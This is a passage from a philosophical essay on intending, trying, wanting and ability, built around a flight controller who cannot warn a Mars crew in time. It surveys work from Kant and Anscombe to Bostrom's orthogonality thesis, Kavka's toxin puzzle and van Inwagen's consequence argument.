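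They think intending is like deciding in this respect, and that a person can therefore try to do something without intending to do it. Suppose you are playing chess against a friend who has a 99% chance of winning. He will be devastated if he loses, but equally devastated if he notices that you aren't trying your hardest, and he is good at noticing. You should therefore try your hardest to win, although you neither want nor intend to win. Your reason for trying is not a reason to win, just as the man who pushes the wall for exercise has no reason there to move it.

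In *Let me go and try* (2021), Ludwig proposed that "she tried to do it" simply means that she did something with the intention of doing it. If so, any limit that belief places on what people can intend also limits what they can try to do. He can therefore say that people try to do what they believe is impossible only if he also says that they intend to do it. Adams agrees that trying involves intending but draws the opposite conclusion, that nobody can try or intend to do what they believe is impossible. Holguín and Lederman avoid the choice by denying that trying involves intending.

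Ludwig's best example of intending the impossible comes from "The Ledge", a short story by Lawrence Sargent Hall. A fisherman, his son and his nephew are stranded on a rock as the tide rises. The fisherman wedges his feet into a crevice and holds his son on his shoulders, although he knows that they will both drown. Ludwig says that he tries and intends to save his son. One could say instead that he intends only to keep the boy alive for as long as he can, which is possible and would explain everything he does. Ludwig thinks this reading falsifies the story, because nothing means more to the fisherman than saving his son. Unlike the man at the wall, the fisherman desperately wants to succeed. But Ludwig also says it would be ignoble not to try, which gives the fisherman a reason that does not depend on success. It is hard to tell from the fisherman's actions which of the two intentions he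 has.

Other philosophers think intention requires much more than not believing that one will fail. In *Trying Cognitivism*, Archer defends the strong belief thesis, which holds that anyone who intends to do something believes that she *will* do it. The thesis would explain why conflicting intentions are irrational. Someone who intends to spend all of tomorrow in Paris and all of tomorrow in Rome would believe that she will do both, and inconsistent beliefs are already irrational.

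The obvious counterexample is a man who intends to move a heavy log from his porch but isn't sure he can. Defenders of the thesis usually say that he intends only to *try* to lift it. John Brunero objected that this gets the man's obligations wrong. Suppose the man believes he must bend his knees to lift the log but does not intend to bend them. He seems irrational because he is neglecting a necessary means to his end. But if his end is only to try, he need not bend his knees, since people can try to lift logs with straight legs.

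Archer answered that trying requires good faith, meaning that a person tries to do something only if she does everything she believes is necessary for it and correctly believes is entirely up to her. Bending his knees is up to the man, so he must bend them to count as trying. This requirement would also exclude Ludwig's motionless batter, who knows that he needs to swing and could easily do so. It would not require him to believe that he can hit the ball 50 metres. But the requirement seems too strict if going to Everest was still up to the climber when she gave up, because she counts as having tried although she never went to the mountain. Archer's idea of trying is more demanding than Holguín and Lederman's.

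### What people say about impossible intentions

Philosophers disagree about these cases, so Buckwalter, Rose and Turri asked members of the public about them in *Impossible Intentions*. In their first experiment, 540 adults in the United States each read one of five stories, several based on examples from the philosophical literature. In one, enemy soldiers are about to torture a captured military operative called Arnold. He believes that human brain chemistry makes it impossible to withstand such torture, but he says, "It's impossible but I will withstand the torture." Other participants read a version in which he thinks it is possible. The remaining stories concerned a lifeguard, a heroin addict, a physicist with an unsolved proof and a man whose car blocks his neighbour's.

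Participants rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). The statement that the character intended to do the action received an average rating of 5.25 when the character thought success impossible and 6.32 when the character thought it possible. Belief in impossibility made participants less willing to say that the character intended the action, but on average they still agreed. They also tended to agree that the character had decided to do it, with an average of 5.44 in the impossible version. This counts against the idea that ordinary speakers won't say someone has decided to do something that person thinks is impossible, although the characters here had announced what they were going to do.

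That announcement is a problem for the experiment because participants may simply have been reporting how Arnold saw himself. The second experiment, with 290 people in the final analysis, tested this possibility with the physicist, Sabrina. She believes that the laws of mathematics make her proof impossible but says she will solve it.

| What Sabrina believes | Choice between "does intend" and "does not intend" | Choice between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends" |
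|---|---|---|
| The proof is impossible | 94% said she intends to solve it | 46% said she intends to solve it |
| The proof is possible | 100% | 92% |

When given the option, more than half of participants said that Sabrina was only telling herself she intended to solve an impossible proof. Buckwalter and colleagues saw two possible explanations. People may think that such intentions cannot exist, and may have merely adopted the character's point of view when answering the earlier questions. Or they may think that such intentions can exist but are irrational, and did not want to attribute one to Sabrina without more evidence.

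The third experiment kept the "only telling herself" option and added a sentence to the story saying that Sabrina cancels all her other work and devotes her time, attention and resources to the proof. When she thought solving it was impossible, 49 of 60 people (82%) said she actually intended to solve it, compared with 77 of 80 (96%) when she thought it was possible.

The added sentence makes Sabrina's commitment more convincing but her belief less so, because someone who gives up everything else to work on a proof may not be quite sure that it is impossible. The researchers excluded 19 people who answered a question about her belief incorrectly. They had assigned people at random to the two versions, so the final groups of 60 and 80 suggest that most of the 19 had read the impossible one. Those who remained said that Sabrina believed the proof was impossible, but some may only have been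 repeating the story. The researchers acknowledge that people find it hard to accept that something in a story is completely impossible.

Thalberg distinguished actions that conflict with laws of nature the agent accepts, such as flying by flapping one's hands, from actions that nobody has the technical means to perform, such as curing certain diseases. The experiments mixed several kinds of impossibility without comparing them. No character tried anything like sending a signal faster than light, so we cannot assume that people would respond the same way to the controller.

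The survey results matter to philosophers who appeal to what we would ordinarily say, as Ludwig does explicitly. They are less of a problem for Archer, who thinks that "intend" can have a narrower meaning in a theory than in conversation. Many people call spiders insects, but this does not show that biologists are wrong to exclude them. Survey evidence that people apply the word "intend" to Sabrina cannot show that her intention is rational or that a theory of action should use the word as they do.

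If an intention is a commitment that guides planning, Sabrina seems to have one. She clears her diary and can plan which approach to take first, because she doesn't know where each will fail. The controller already knows why her warning will fail. She can press the key, and perhaps in doing so she tries to warn them, but she would have nothing more to plan if she committed to warning them in time.

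## What limits what an agent can want?

The flight controller knows that she cannot warn the crew in time, but she still wants them to find out about the pump before it fails. On the speed-limit picture, she is free to want this or anything else. This may mean that a desire can be about anything, even the impossible. It may also mean that a creature with a body and a brain could have any of these desires, or that she can choose what she wants. The first claim could be true even if the other two are false. People might be able to want the past undone even if some other desire is too complicated for any brain to hold, and even if nobody chooses their desires the way they choose what to eat.

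### Wanting the impossible

Kant defined desire by its power to bring about its object, and critics objected that people also have mere wishes, which nobody expects to bring about anything on their own. In a note to the Introduction of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he agreed that people wish for things they know they cannot produce, even impossible things such as undoing the past or abolishing the time between now and a moment they long for. But he thought that people who wish still strain to produce what they wish for. Someone full of longing repeatedly rouses his powers and sinks back when he remembers that they are useless, which wears him out. Kant saw the same straining in people who pray to avert disasters that look inevitable. Englert (2017) argues in *Dutifully Wishing* that Kant came to think that wishing has some causal power and moral importance, and bases this on a small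 change between two versions of a footnote.

Kant also wondered why human beings have futile desires. He suggested that if we exerted ourselves only after making sure that we could succeed, we would leave much of our power unused, since we mostly learn what we can do by trying. This explains well why people want things that they *may* be unable to get. It works less well for the longing to undo the past, because nobody has ever discovered by trying that they could do it. Perhaps the tendency is general and extends even to hopeless cases.

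Elizabeth Anscombe tied wanting more closely to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) quotes her remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". In *Intention* (1957), she allowed that people have idle wishes and hopes, but distinguished these from the kind of wanting that interested her, which requires doing something towards getting what one wants. By this standard, someone who longs to undo the past does not want to undo it. Kant and Anscombe therefore disagree less than they seem to about the link between desire and action. Kant thought even a hopeless wish pushes towards action, whereas Anscombe used the absence of action to separate wishing from wanting.

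Anscombe's remark is too strict as an account of desire in general. A woman may crave a mango when she has none and can't be bothered to go to the shop. To allow for such cases, many philosophers say that a person desires something if she is *disposed* to do whatever she believes is likely to bring it about. She need not do it, since she may be asleep or may want something else more.

Impossible desires are a problem for this theory too. The encyclopedia's examples include wanting pi to be a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers), wanting never to have been born, and wanting a committee to decide in one's favour whatever one does. The committee is the most interesting case because it need not involve anything impossible, and the members may well decide as the person hopes. But if she wins them over with a clever speech, she has not got the decision she wanted, because it depended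 on her.

Defenders of the theory can reply that these are only wishes, not desires, or that the dispositions exist but sensible people seldom act on them.

The reply that these are only wishes implies that wishing and desiring are different kinds of state, which is hard to believe when one turns into the other. Suppose the controller takes ten seconds to work out that her message will arrive late. Until then she is ready to press the key to warn the crew in time, and afterwards she isn't. On this reply, the calculation has replaced her desire with a wish. But very little else about her has changed. Her thoughts keep returning to the pump, and she would be just as relieved to learn that someone on board had noticed the problem. It seems simpler to say that she still wants the same thing and has learned that she cannot bring it about.

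Some philosophers define desire in terms of feeling. On their view, someone desires a thing if she is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson supported this view by imagining creatures that have feelings but cannot act. He thought that if it would please them for something to happen, they would seem to want it.

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, sides with Strawson. He describes a man who wants something in the past to have been otherwise, but believes that neither he, nor God, nor a time machine could change it. A defender of the action-based theory can reply that the man still has a disposition to act, because he would act if he believed that some action would help. Milligan thinks that this makes dispositions too easy to have. By similar reasoning, he would have a disposition to create universes, because he would create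 them if he became a god with that job.

Strawson had already proposed that a disposition cannot be triggered by a change that turns a thing into an agent. Otherwise, a heap of chemicals would have a disposition to applaud at the end of an opera, since it would applaud if someone arranged it into a person who liked opera. Milligan wants a stricter rule that also excludes some changes in people who are already agents. But he cannot exclude every change of belief, because an ordinary operagoer applauds only once she believes the opera is over. A defender can ask why that belief is an acceptable trigger when the belief that one can change the past is not. Perhaps the reason is that the operagoer needs to learn only one more fact, while the man would have to give up much of what he knows about how the world works. That is a difference of degree, so there may be no definite answer to whether he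 has the disposition.

Milligan claims that people can fully desire anything they can make sense of. His examples include wanting to fly like a bird, wanting the sun to shine on some remote future date, and wanting something to happen on another planet. He calls some of these desires whimsical, meaning that the person attaches no value to the outcome itself and does not think her life would go better for it. To show that such a desire can still be serious, he imagines a man whose best friend has claimed in a paper that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man wants his friend to be right, so if he understands the paper, he also wants the substance to be water, even though he has no interest in the planet and cannot change what it contains.

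The example also works for things that are logically impossible. If the friend's paper defends a false mathematical conjecture, the man wants something to be true that could not have been true under any laws of nature. He can want this because he understands the conjecture well enough to know what his friend is claiming. Similarly, anyone who understands what it would be for a warning to reach Mars within 3 minutes can want it to happen, even though the speed of light rules it out.

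### Wanting with a brain

A person can want something impossible, but she has to be in some state to want it. If that is a state of her brain, physical law limits what she can want by limiting which states her brain can be in.

Surgeons have produced something like a desire by passing a current through the brain. Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery (*Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, 2009). When they stimulated the lower part of the right parietal cortex, which lies towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move the hand, arm or foot on the left side of the body. Stimulation on the left side of the brain made them want to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although electrodes detected no activity in their muscles.

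In *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, Yong (2009) quotes a patient who said after a weak pulse, "I felt a desire to lick my lips." After a stronger one, he thought he had moved his mouth and spoken, and asked what he had said. The patients used words such as "desire" and "will" without prompting from the researchers.

Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, had the opposite effect. Patients moved but denied that they had. One man bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything. In 1991, Itzhak Fried had stimulated a third region, the supplementary motor area, and produced an urge to move that patients found hard to resist and that seemed to come from outside their own will. Desmurget's patients, by contrast, described the desire as their own.

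Yong thinks the results challenge the view of Descartes and other dualists that the mind exists outside the physical world. They count against the view that physical causes cannot affect the will. However, Descartes believed that the mind and body act on each other, so he could have accepted that a current in the brain produces a desire in the soul. The experiment is evidence that some changes in the brain are enough to produce a feeling of wanting, but it does not show whether the desire is itself a state of the brain.

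There is also some doubt about what the current produced. *Free will debates* points out that nobody tested whether patients could tell an artificial intention from one of their own. It adds that the parietal cortex may make people aware of intentions that begin elsewhere in the brain. According to *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder*, some researchers give the key role in voluntary action to an area in the frontal lobe rather than the parietal cortex.

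*Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* describes an attempt to stimulate the parietal cortex with magnetic pulses from outside the head, which produced no sensation of movement. This is weak evidence against Desmurget's result, because the pulses lasted half a second rather than Desmurget's four seconds and mostly targeted a different part of the region, and because the study looked for a sensation of movement, not an intention to move. But a tumour may have reorganised the brain of at least one of Desmurget's patients, so his results may not hold for everyone.

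Anscombe would also question whether the man who reported a desire to lick his lips really had one, since he did not lick them and so the primitive sign of wanting was missing. The current may have given him only the feeling that usually accompanies a desire, or he may have briefly wanted to lick his lips but too weakly to do it, and his report fits both possibilities.

### Which minds can have which goals

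In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is a highly intelligent machine that wants only to calculate more and more digits of pi. He claimed only that intelligence does not rule out such machines, not that they are likely.

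The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom noted that a very simple mind may be unable to have a very complicated goal, because the goal has to fit in its memory and guide its decisions. He also noted that an intelligent mind might not stay intelligent for long if it could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid.

Goals can quickly become too large for a mind to store. Suppose a creature's goal is a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, and that outcomes differ in 30 yes-or-no respects, such as whether it rains or whether a certain pump is working. There are then 2³⁰ possible outcomes, or about a billion. They can be ranked in (2³⁰)! ways, which is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰. A memory of *n* bits can be in only 2ⁿ states, so a creature that could have any of these rankings as its goal would need at least log₂((2³⁰)!) bits.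 This is about 31 billion bits, or almost 4 gigabytes. With 60 respects instead of 30, it would need more than 8 billion gigabytes.

A ranking that follows a simple rule takes far less room to store. "The more digits of pi, the better" fits in one line, and so does "the message should arrive before it was sent". But there are far fewer short descriptions than possible rankings, so most rankings have no short description. A physical mind can therefore easily want something that the laws of nature forbid, but it can't have a goal whose ranking is too complicated to store, even if every outcome in that ranking is possible.

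Philosophers who think some goals are irrational in themselves have a more serious objection to Bostrom. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, or that he will be a different person then. Parfit thought this pattern of concern was plainly irrational. If he was right, and if a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice and correct irrational goals, then such an agent could not have just any goal.

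Bostrom replied to Parfit's example that by "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The man in the example might be excellent at all of these and use them to schedule his dental work on Tuesdays. The thesis could then be true even if his preferences are irrational.

This reply works, but it makes the thesis narrower than it first sounds by leaving out the ability to judge whether an end is worth having. Parfit's supporters can say that an agent able to understand anything would also understand why its goals were foolish, but the agent would still have to care. Locke's drunkard understood what drink was doing to him and went on drinking. The objection that a better mind would have kept its resolution to stop assumes that a better mind would have a stronger will, which needs its own argument.

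### Choosing what to want

Even if a brain can hold a desire, the person may not be able to choose whether to have it. Arthur Schopenhauer argued in *On the Freedom of the Will* (1839) that people notice only that they can do what they will, and mistake this for the freedom to will one thing or another. He described a man who finishes work at six o'clock and reflects that he could go to the theatre, climb the tower to see the sunset, or walk out of the city gate and never come back. The man tells himself that going home to his wife is just as free a choice. Schopenhauer thought the man could leave the city if he willed to, but that at any given moment he "can will only one definite thing".

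He also said of himself that he could give everything he owned to the poor *if* he willed it, but that he could not will it because the opposing motives had too much power over him. In his view, each person is born with a character that determines how motives affect them. Experience can teach people better ways to get what they want, but it cannot change what they ultimately want.

Part of this argument depends on determinism, since Schopenhauer held that motives and character together necessitate each act of will. But the claim that people do not choose their desires does not need determinism. If a desire to leave the city came to the man by chance, he still would not have chosen it.

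People have a real but indirect power over their desires, much like their power over their weight. Someone who dislikes olives can learn to enjoy them by eating one a day, and a man who wants to stop craving drink can avoid the street with the tavern. These cases are the obvious objection to Schopenhauer, who would answer that people do such things because of something else they already want, such as to fit in at dinner or to keep their health. If they chose that desire too, they must have chosen it because of another one, and eventually there must be a desire they did not choose.

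Harry Frankfurt described a limit on the will that he called volitional necessity. In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), he discussed Martin Luther's supposed declaration that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant and knew which words to say, but Frankfurt argued that he could not bring himself to *will* it because of what he cared about. This limit differs from an addict's craving, or from a fear of ladders that someone might want cured, because the person accepts it and would not want to be without it.

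Another of Frankfurt's examples is a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds that she cannot do it, although she still thinks it would be best. She learns the limits of her will by trying to exceed them, as a person might learn the limits of her strength. One could object that she wanted to keep the child more than she had realised, and that "could not" exaggerates "did not want to". Frankfurt might accept much of that description, but he argues that people cannot change some of their own wants, and that the mother may not regard this as a loss of freedom. He thought that a person with no such limits would hardly have a character at all.

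Gregory Kavka's "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983) describes a limit on intention that comes from reasons instead of character. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if you have it, you will be paid tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. You may not arrange an outside incentive to drink, such as a bet with a friend, or have a hypnotist implant the intention.

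Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid a day of that illness. The possible results are then as follows.

| | You drink | You do not drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You did not intend to at midnight | −$10,000 | $0 |

Tomorrow afternoon, the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking the toxin cannot change that. Either way, you do better by $10,000 if you don't drink it. You can work this out tonight, so you expect not to drink. But intending to drink means being committed to drinking, and it is hard to see how you could commit to something you expect to have no reason to do. You therefore seem likely to end up with nothing, even though you would gladly have drunk the toxin for a million dollars.

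Kavka concluded that we cannot form intentions simply because it would pay to have them. To intend an act, we need reasons to do it, and here the only large reward is for the intention. David Gauthier disagreed. He argued that a rational person can adopt the plan of intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it, because the plan leaves her $990,000 better off than she would be without it. Having adopted the plan, he argued, she should carry it out. A critic will ask why she should make herself ill in the afternoon when the money is already in the bank. The dispute is over whether a plan that was worth adopting gives someone a reason to keep to it after it has paid off.

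Kavka's toxin puzzle is almost the reverse of the controller's situation. The controller has an excellent reason to warn the crew in time, but the speed of light prevents it. In the puzzle, no law of nature or lack of skill prevents you from drinking the toxin. If Kavka is right, you still cannot intend to drink it, so being physically able to do something doesn't guarantee that you can intend it.

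Similarly, you can't seem to acquire a desire just because someone offers to pay you for it. If the billionaire offered a million dollars for *wanting* to be ill tomorrow, you would want to have that desire, but illness would not become any more attractive. You might spend the evening trying to persuade yourself that a day in bed would be restful, but this indirect method probably wouldn't work by midnight.

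### Fitting desires to what is possible

If people can change their desires slowly, perhaps they should stop wanting what they cannot have. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, born a slave in the first century AD, taught something close to this. His *Handbook* begins by separating what is up to us, including our desires and judgements, from what is not, including our bodies, property and reputation. It advises people to want things to happen as they do happen. Davies quotes his reply to anyone who threatens him: "you can chain my leg, but not even Zeus can overcome my decision".

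Davies reads Epictetus as allowing people to make plans and use external things with care, as long as they place no real value on the things themselves. Epictetus compared life to a ball game, in which good players throw and catch carefully although the ball is worth nothing to them. The controller could follow this advice by sending the best repair instructions she can without making her happiness depend on whether they arrive in time.

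Descartes gave himself a similar rule in the *Discourse on Method* (1637), which was to try to change his desires rather than the order of the world. He argued that only our thoughts are completely in our power, so once we have done our best, whatever we fail to get is impossible for us. We are not miserable because we lack wings, and he thought we would not be miserable without health during an illness, or freedom in prison, if we came to see them as equally out of reach. He admitted that this takes long practice.

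The comparison with wings is imperfect because a prisoner's situation can change. No one could have given Descartes wings, but a prisoner's friends may get him released, or his jailer may change his mind. A prisoner who stops wanting freedom may also miss a chance to leave.

Jon Elster examined this danger in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences like the fox's "adaptive". He distinguished them from preferences produced by "character planning", in which a person deliberately shapes her own desires, as Epictetus and Descartes recommended. The fox's preference changes without his choosing or noticing it, because wanting what he cannot have is unpleasant. Elster added that the fox thinks less of what is out of reach, whereas someone who plans her character tends to learn to think more of what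 she can get.

He worried about how such preferences affect politics. If we judge a society by how far it gives people what they want, an oppressive one can rate better by making people too discouraged to want more. He also had to separate adaptation from learning, since people often change their minds for good reasons. One of his tests was whether the new preference lasts when the option returns. If the fox finds the grapes delicious as soon as someone lowers the branch, its earlier dislike was only adaptation. Someone who learned to prefer the city by living in both the city and the country will usually still prefer it when she could easily move back.

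Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences formed in response to limited options are rational. A boy who is too short for professional basketball may take up rowing and come to love it. His preference arose because he could not play basketball, but that is no reason to distrust it. Bruckner's test is whether a person approves of the preference when she thinks about it. The rower can know how he came to prefer rowing and still be glad of it, while the fox in the fable would be embarrassed to learn why he thinks the grapes are sour. The weakness of this test is that oppression can affect people's judgements of their preferences as well as the preferences, so someone who has learned to expect very little may approve of wanting very little.

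In *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?* (2020), Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent tested whether people react as the fox did. Participants did a practice task and received randomly assigned feedback. Those told that they had done badly expected a top score in the next round to bring them less happiness than those told that they had done well. But when the researchers then told participants that they had got the top score, those who had failed in practice were about as happy as those who had succeeded, so failure had led them to underestimate how much they would value success.

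The participants who failed made the fox's mistake, which supports Elster's suspicion. But the goal in the experiments was a score on an unfamiliar task, not freedom or health, and a prediction of happiness is not quite the same as a desire. The participants also had little time to find anything else to enjoy, unlike Bruckner's rower.

The result also gives some support to Kant's explanation of futile desires. People who stop valuing a goal after one failure may never find out that they could have reached it, and in these experiments the failure was not real. The risk is much smaller when a law of nature rules the goal out, since no amount of practice will enable the controller to send a message faster than light. Descartes's rule is therefore safest in such cases. Even so, Milligan mentions people in mourning, who want someone back and know that nothing can be done, and few of them would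 take a pill to stop wanting it.

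## If physical law fixes what happens, what can an agent do?

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature rule out both the telephone call that the flight controller never makes to her supervisor and a timely warning to the crew. Whether she was any more able to make the call than to send a signal faster than light depends on what it means to be able to do something.

### What "can" means

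An action can be possible given a person's body, her surroundings and the laws of nature without being something she can do. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, describe a small child called Susie who has never got a dart to stick in the board. Nothing rules out a bullseye on her next throw, but few adults would agree if she said she could hit one. Counting only what would be normal would leave out some things she can do. Susie can say "The world is everything that is the case" because she speaks English, although small children hardly ever talk like that.

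Susie lacks control over where the dart goes. The conditional analysis of ability tries to capture this by asking what would happen if a person tried. G. E. Moore proposed a version in 1912 that used "chose" instead of "tried", following Hume's account of liberty, and later philosophers came to prefer this one:

> S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

If the controller tried to ring her supervisor, she would get through, so she can make the call. If she tried to warn the crew in time, her message would still take 12 minutes to reach Mars, so she cannot warn them. (Anyone who thinks she can't try what she knows to be impossible can imagine that she has forgotten about the delay. The message would be just as late.)

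Compatibilists like this analysis because determinism does not make such conditionals false. A glass would break if someone dropped it on a stone floor, even if the past and the laws ensure that nobody ever will. Likewise, the controller's call would have gone through if she had tried to make it, even if the past and the laws ensured that she would not try.

Skilled people who fail are a problem for the analysis. J. L. Austin pointed out that a good golfer can miss an easy shot that she was able to make. Since she tried and missed, it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* suggests that a defender could say the golfer has the general ability to make such shots but lacked the specific ability to make this one. That reply helps less when trying causes the failure. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes,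 but if he tried to, he would notice his breathing and breathe oddly.

In 1968 Keith Lehrer gave the best-known counterexample to the conditional analysis. He imagines being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and cannot bring himself to choose one. It may still be true that he would have taken one if he had chosen to, since he would then have been free of the aversion. The analysis therefore implies that he can take one, even though he is "utterly unable" to touch them.

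Suppose, similarly, that the controller has a colleague in the control room who dreads telephones so severely that nothing could get her to try to call anyone. If she tried to make the call, she would succeed, because she would try only if the dread had lifted. But while the dread lasts, she cannot make it.

One response, in the spirit of Albritton's separation of will from ability, is that the colleague is physically able to ring and that the analysis was only about physical ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that our ordinary notion of ability also has psychological requirements. Christopher Peacocke proposed adding the condition that the situation in which the person tries must be a close possibility, one we could not safely assume won't arise. But if the colleague's dread comes and goes unpredictably, she could easily have been in the mood to try, even though she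 is unable to ring while the dread lasts.

### Available actions

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the idea that ability depends on what would happen if a person tried, but they change what the person has to try. On their account, S can do A if and only if there is some practically available action B such that S would do A if S tried to do B. The man can breathe normally because he can try to write a paper, and he would breathe normally if he did. A golfer who misses because of a sudden gust was still able to make the shot if she would have made it by aiming slightly to the right.

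This also gives a neat account of what people cannot help doing. Let 𝒜 be the set of actions practically available to someone, and write B > A for "if she tried to do B, she would do A". Then:

- she can do A if B > A for *at least one* B in 𝒜;
- she cannot help doing A if B > A for *every* B in 𝒜.

On the older analysis, a person cannot help doing something if she would do it even if she tried not to. This gives strange results for a lift whose two buttons an electrician has wired the wrong way round. A man who tries to avoid the basement presses the ground-floor button and ends up in the basement, and if he tries to avoid the ground floor, he ends up there instead. So the analysis implies that, before he presses anything, he cannot help going to the basement and cannot help going to the ground floor. On the new account neither is true, because there is a button that would take him to each.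 The controller, however, cannot help being late, because the crew will hear too late whether she sends a voice message, sends a text or asks someone else in the room to do it.

What an agent can do depends on which actions are practically available to her. Mandelkern and colleagues give a rule of thumb rather than a strict definition. An action is available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of reaching or avoiding the goal, which requires her to know that it is a way to do so. A man with Lehrer's phobia could not reasonably decide to take the candy, so he cannot take it.

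How much an agent must know to be able to do something depends on how we describe her situation. Suppose a plane is falling, and one of 100 buttons turns on the autopilot while the others ignite the fuel. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, a passenger who doesn't know which button to press should not say "I can!" Yet someone who knows that it is button seven could truthfully say that the passenger can, since she only has to press it. Mandelkern and colleagues distinguish a subjective reading of "can", which takes account only of what the agent knows, from an objective reading, which takes account of all the relevant facts.

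Both readings give the right result for the phobic man as long as he knows about his phobia. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, imagine a woman called Mari whose well-meaning therapist has convinced her that she has no phobia, so it would be reasonable for her to decide to take a red candy. On the subjective reading she can therefore take one, but in fact she can't even try. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, makes the same objection. The objective reading avoids the objection because the phobia is one of the facts.

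In the third control room case, the pump has already failed, one of 100 codes would restart it, and there is time to send only one.

| | Conditional analysis | Available actions, given what she knows | Available actions, given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller rings her supervisor | Can | Can | Can |
| The controller warns the crew in time | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |
| The controller restarts the pump without knowing the code | Unclear | Unclear | Can |
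| The colleague rings despite a dread she knows about | Can | Cannot | Cannot |
| The colleague rings despite a dread she doesn't know about | Can | Can | Cannot |

When someone doesn't know the code or doesn't know about the dread, the answer depends on the reading. The warning is impossible on every reading, because no fact the controller could learn would give her a way to succeed.

Kearl and Wallace have a deeper objection, which also applies to the objective reading. The golfer is able to make the shot because aiming to the right is available to her, but it is available only if she is able to try it. We cannot explain that ability by pointing to some further thing she could try first, because the same question would arise about that. The account explains why people can do complicated things by assuming that they can do simple ones. Kittle thinks this makes the analysis circular. On the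 usual view, trying to do something just is acting, under a description that does not guarantee success, so asking whether the colleague can try to ring repeats the original question.

How serious this is depends on what the account is for. Mandelkern and colleagues were mainly studying what sentences with "can" mean, and they say they are not trying to explain ability in terms of something else. A good account of meaning can take some abilities for granted. But an account that does so cannot settle the dispute about determinism, because incompatibilists doubt that the controller was able to try to ring her supervisor. Their argument for this doubt does not depend on any particular analysis of "can".

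### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen gave the argument its best-known form in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Le Gousse (2012), in *Comment peut-on violer les lois de la nature ?*, also credits Carl Ginet, David Wiggins and James Lamb with versions of it. The argument is roughly that if determinism is true, what we do follows from the distant past and the laws of nature. Neither of these is up to us, so what we do is not up to us either.

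To check that the conclusion follows, let P be a complete description of the world at some moment before anyone was born, let L be all the laws of nature, and let C be the statement that the controller does not ring her supervisor. Write N(p) for "p is true, and nobody has, or ever had, a choice about whether it is true". Van Inwagen used two rules of inference, Alpha and Beta. Alpha is that nobody has a choice about anything that is necessarily true. Beta is that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether p leads to q, then nobody has a choice about q.

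| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Necessarily, if P, then if L, then C | Determinism |
| 2 | N(if P, then if L, then C) | Step 1 and Alpha |
| 3 | N(P) | Nobody has a choice about the distant past |
| 4 | N(if L, then C) | Steps 2 and 3 and Beta |
| 5 | N(L) | Nobody has a choice about the laws |
| 6 | N(C) | Steps 4 and 5 and Beta |

Since C could be any true statement about what anyone does, nobody ever has a choice about anything.

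The argument assumes determinism at step 1 without trying to prove it. In *Physics and Free Will*, Ismael explains why physics makes the assumption worth taking seriously. One could in principle use Newton's laws to calculate every movement your hands will ever make from the positions and momenta of all the particles in the universe a billion years ago. Quantum mechanics has replaced Newton's theory and is not deterministic on the usual interpretation, but Ismael thinks this complicates the problem without making it easier. If a random event in the controller's brain had made her pick up the telephone, that would not obviously have been up to her either.

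Steps 3 and 5 seem hard to deny. Nobody can now do anything about the state of the world before there were people, and nobody can change the law of gravity. Beta also looks safe. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether a comet will hit the Earth, or about whether the impact will cause a tidal wave, then nobody has a choice about whether there will be a tidal wave.

Even so, Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta is faulty. Suppose the controller has a coin in her pocket that nobody tosses. She has no choice about the fact that it does not land heads, since she cannot make a coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta together then imply that she has no choice about the fact that it lands neither heads nor tails. But she does have a choice about that, because she could toss it. Anthony Kenny had noticed something similar about ability in 1975.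 He could pick a card that was either red or black from a face-down pack, but he could not pick a red one on request, or a black one.

Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of N. On the new definition, nobody has a choice about p if nobody could do anything that *might* make p false. The controller now has a choice about the coin not landing heads, since it might land heads if she tossed it, so the counterexample fails. But step 5 now means that nobody could do anything such that, if they did it, the laws might be false. David Lewis had by then argued that a compatibilist can deny this.

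### Breaking a law of nature

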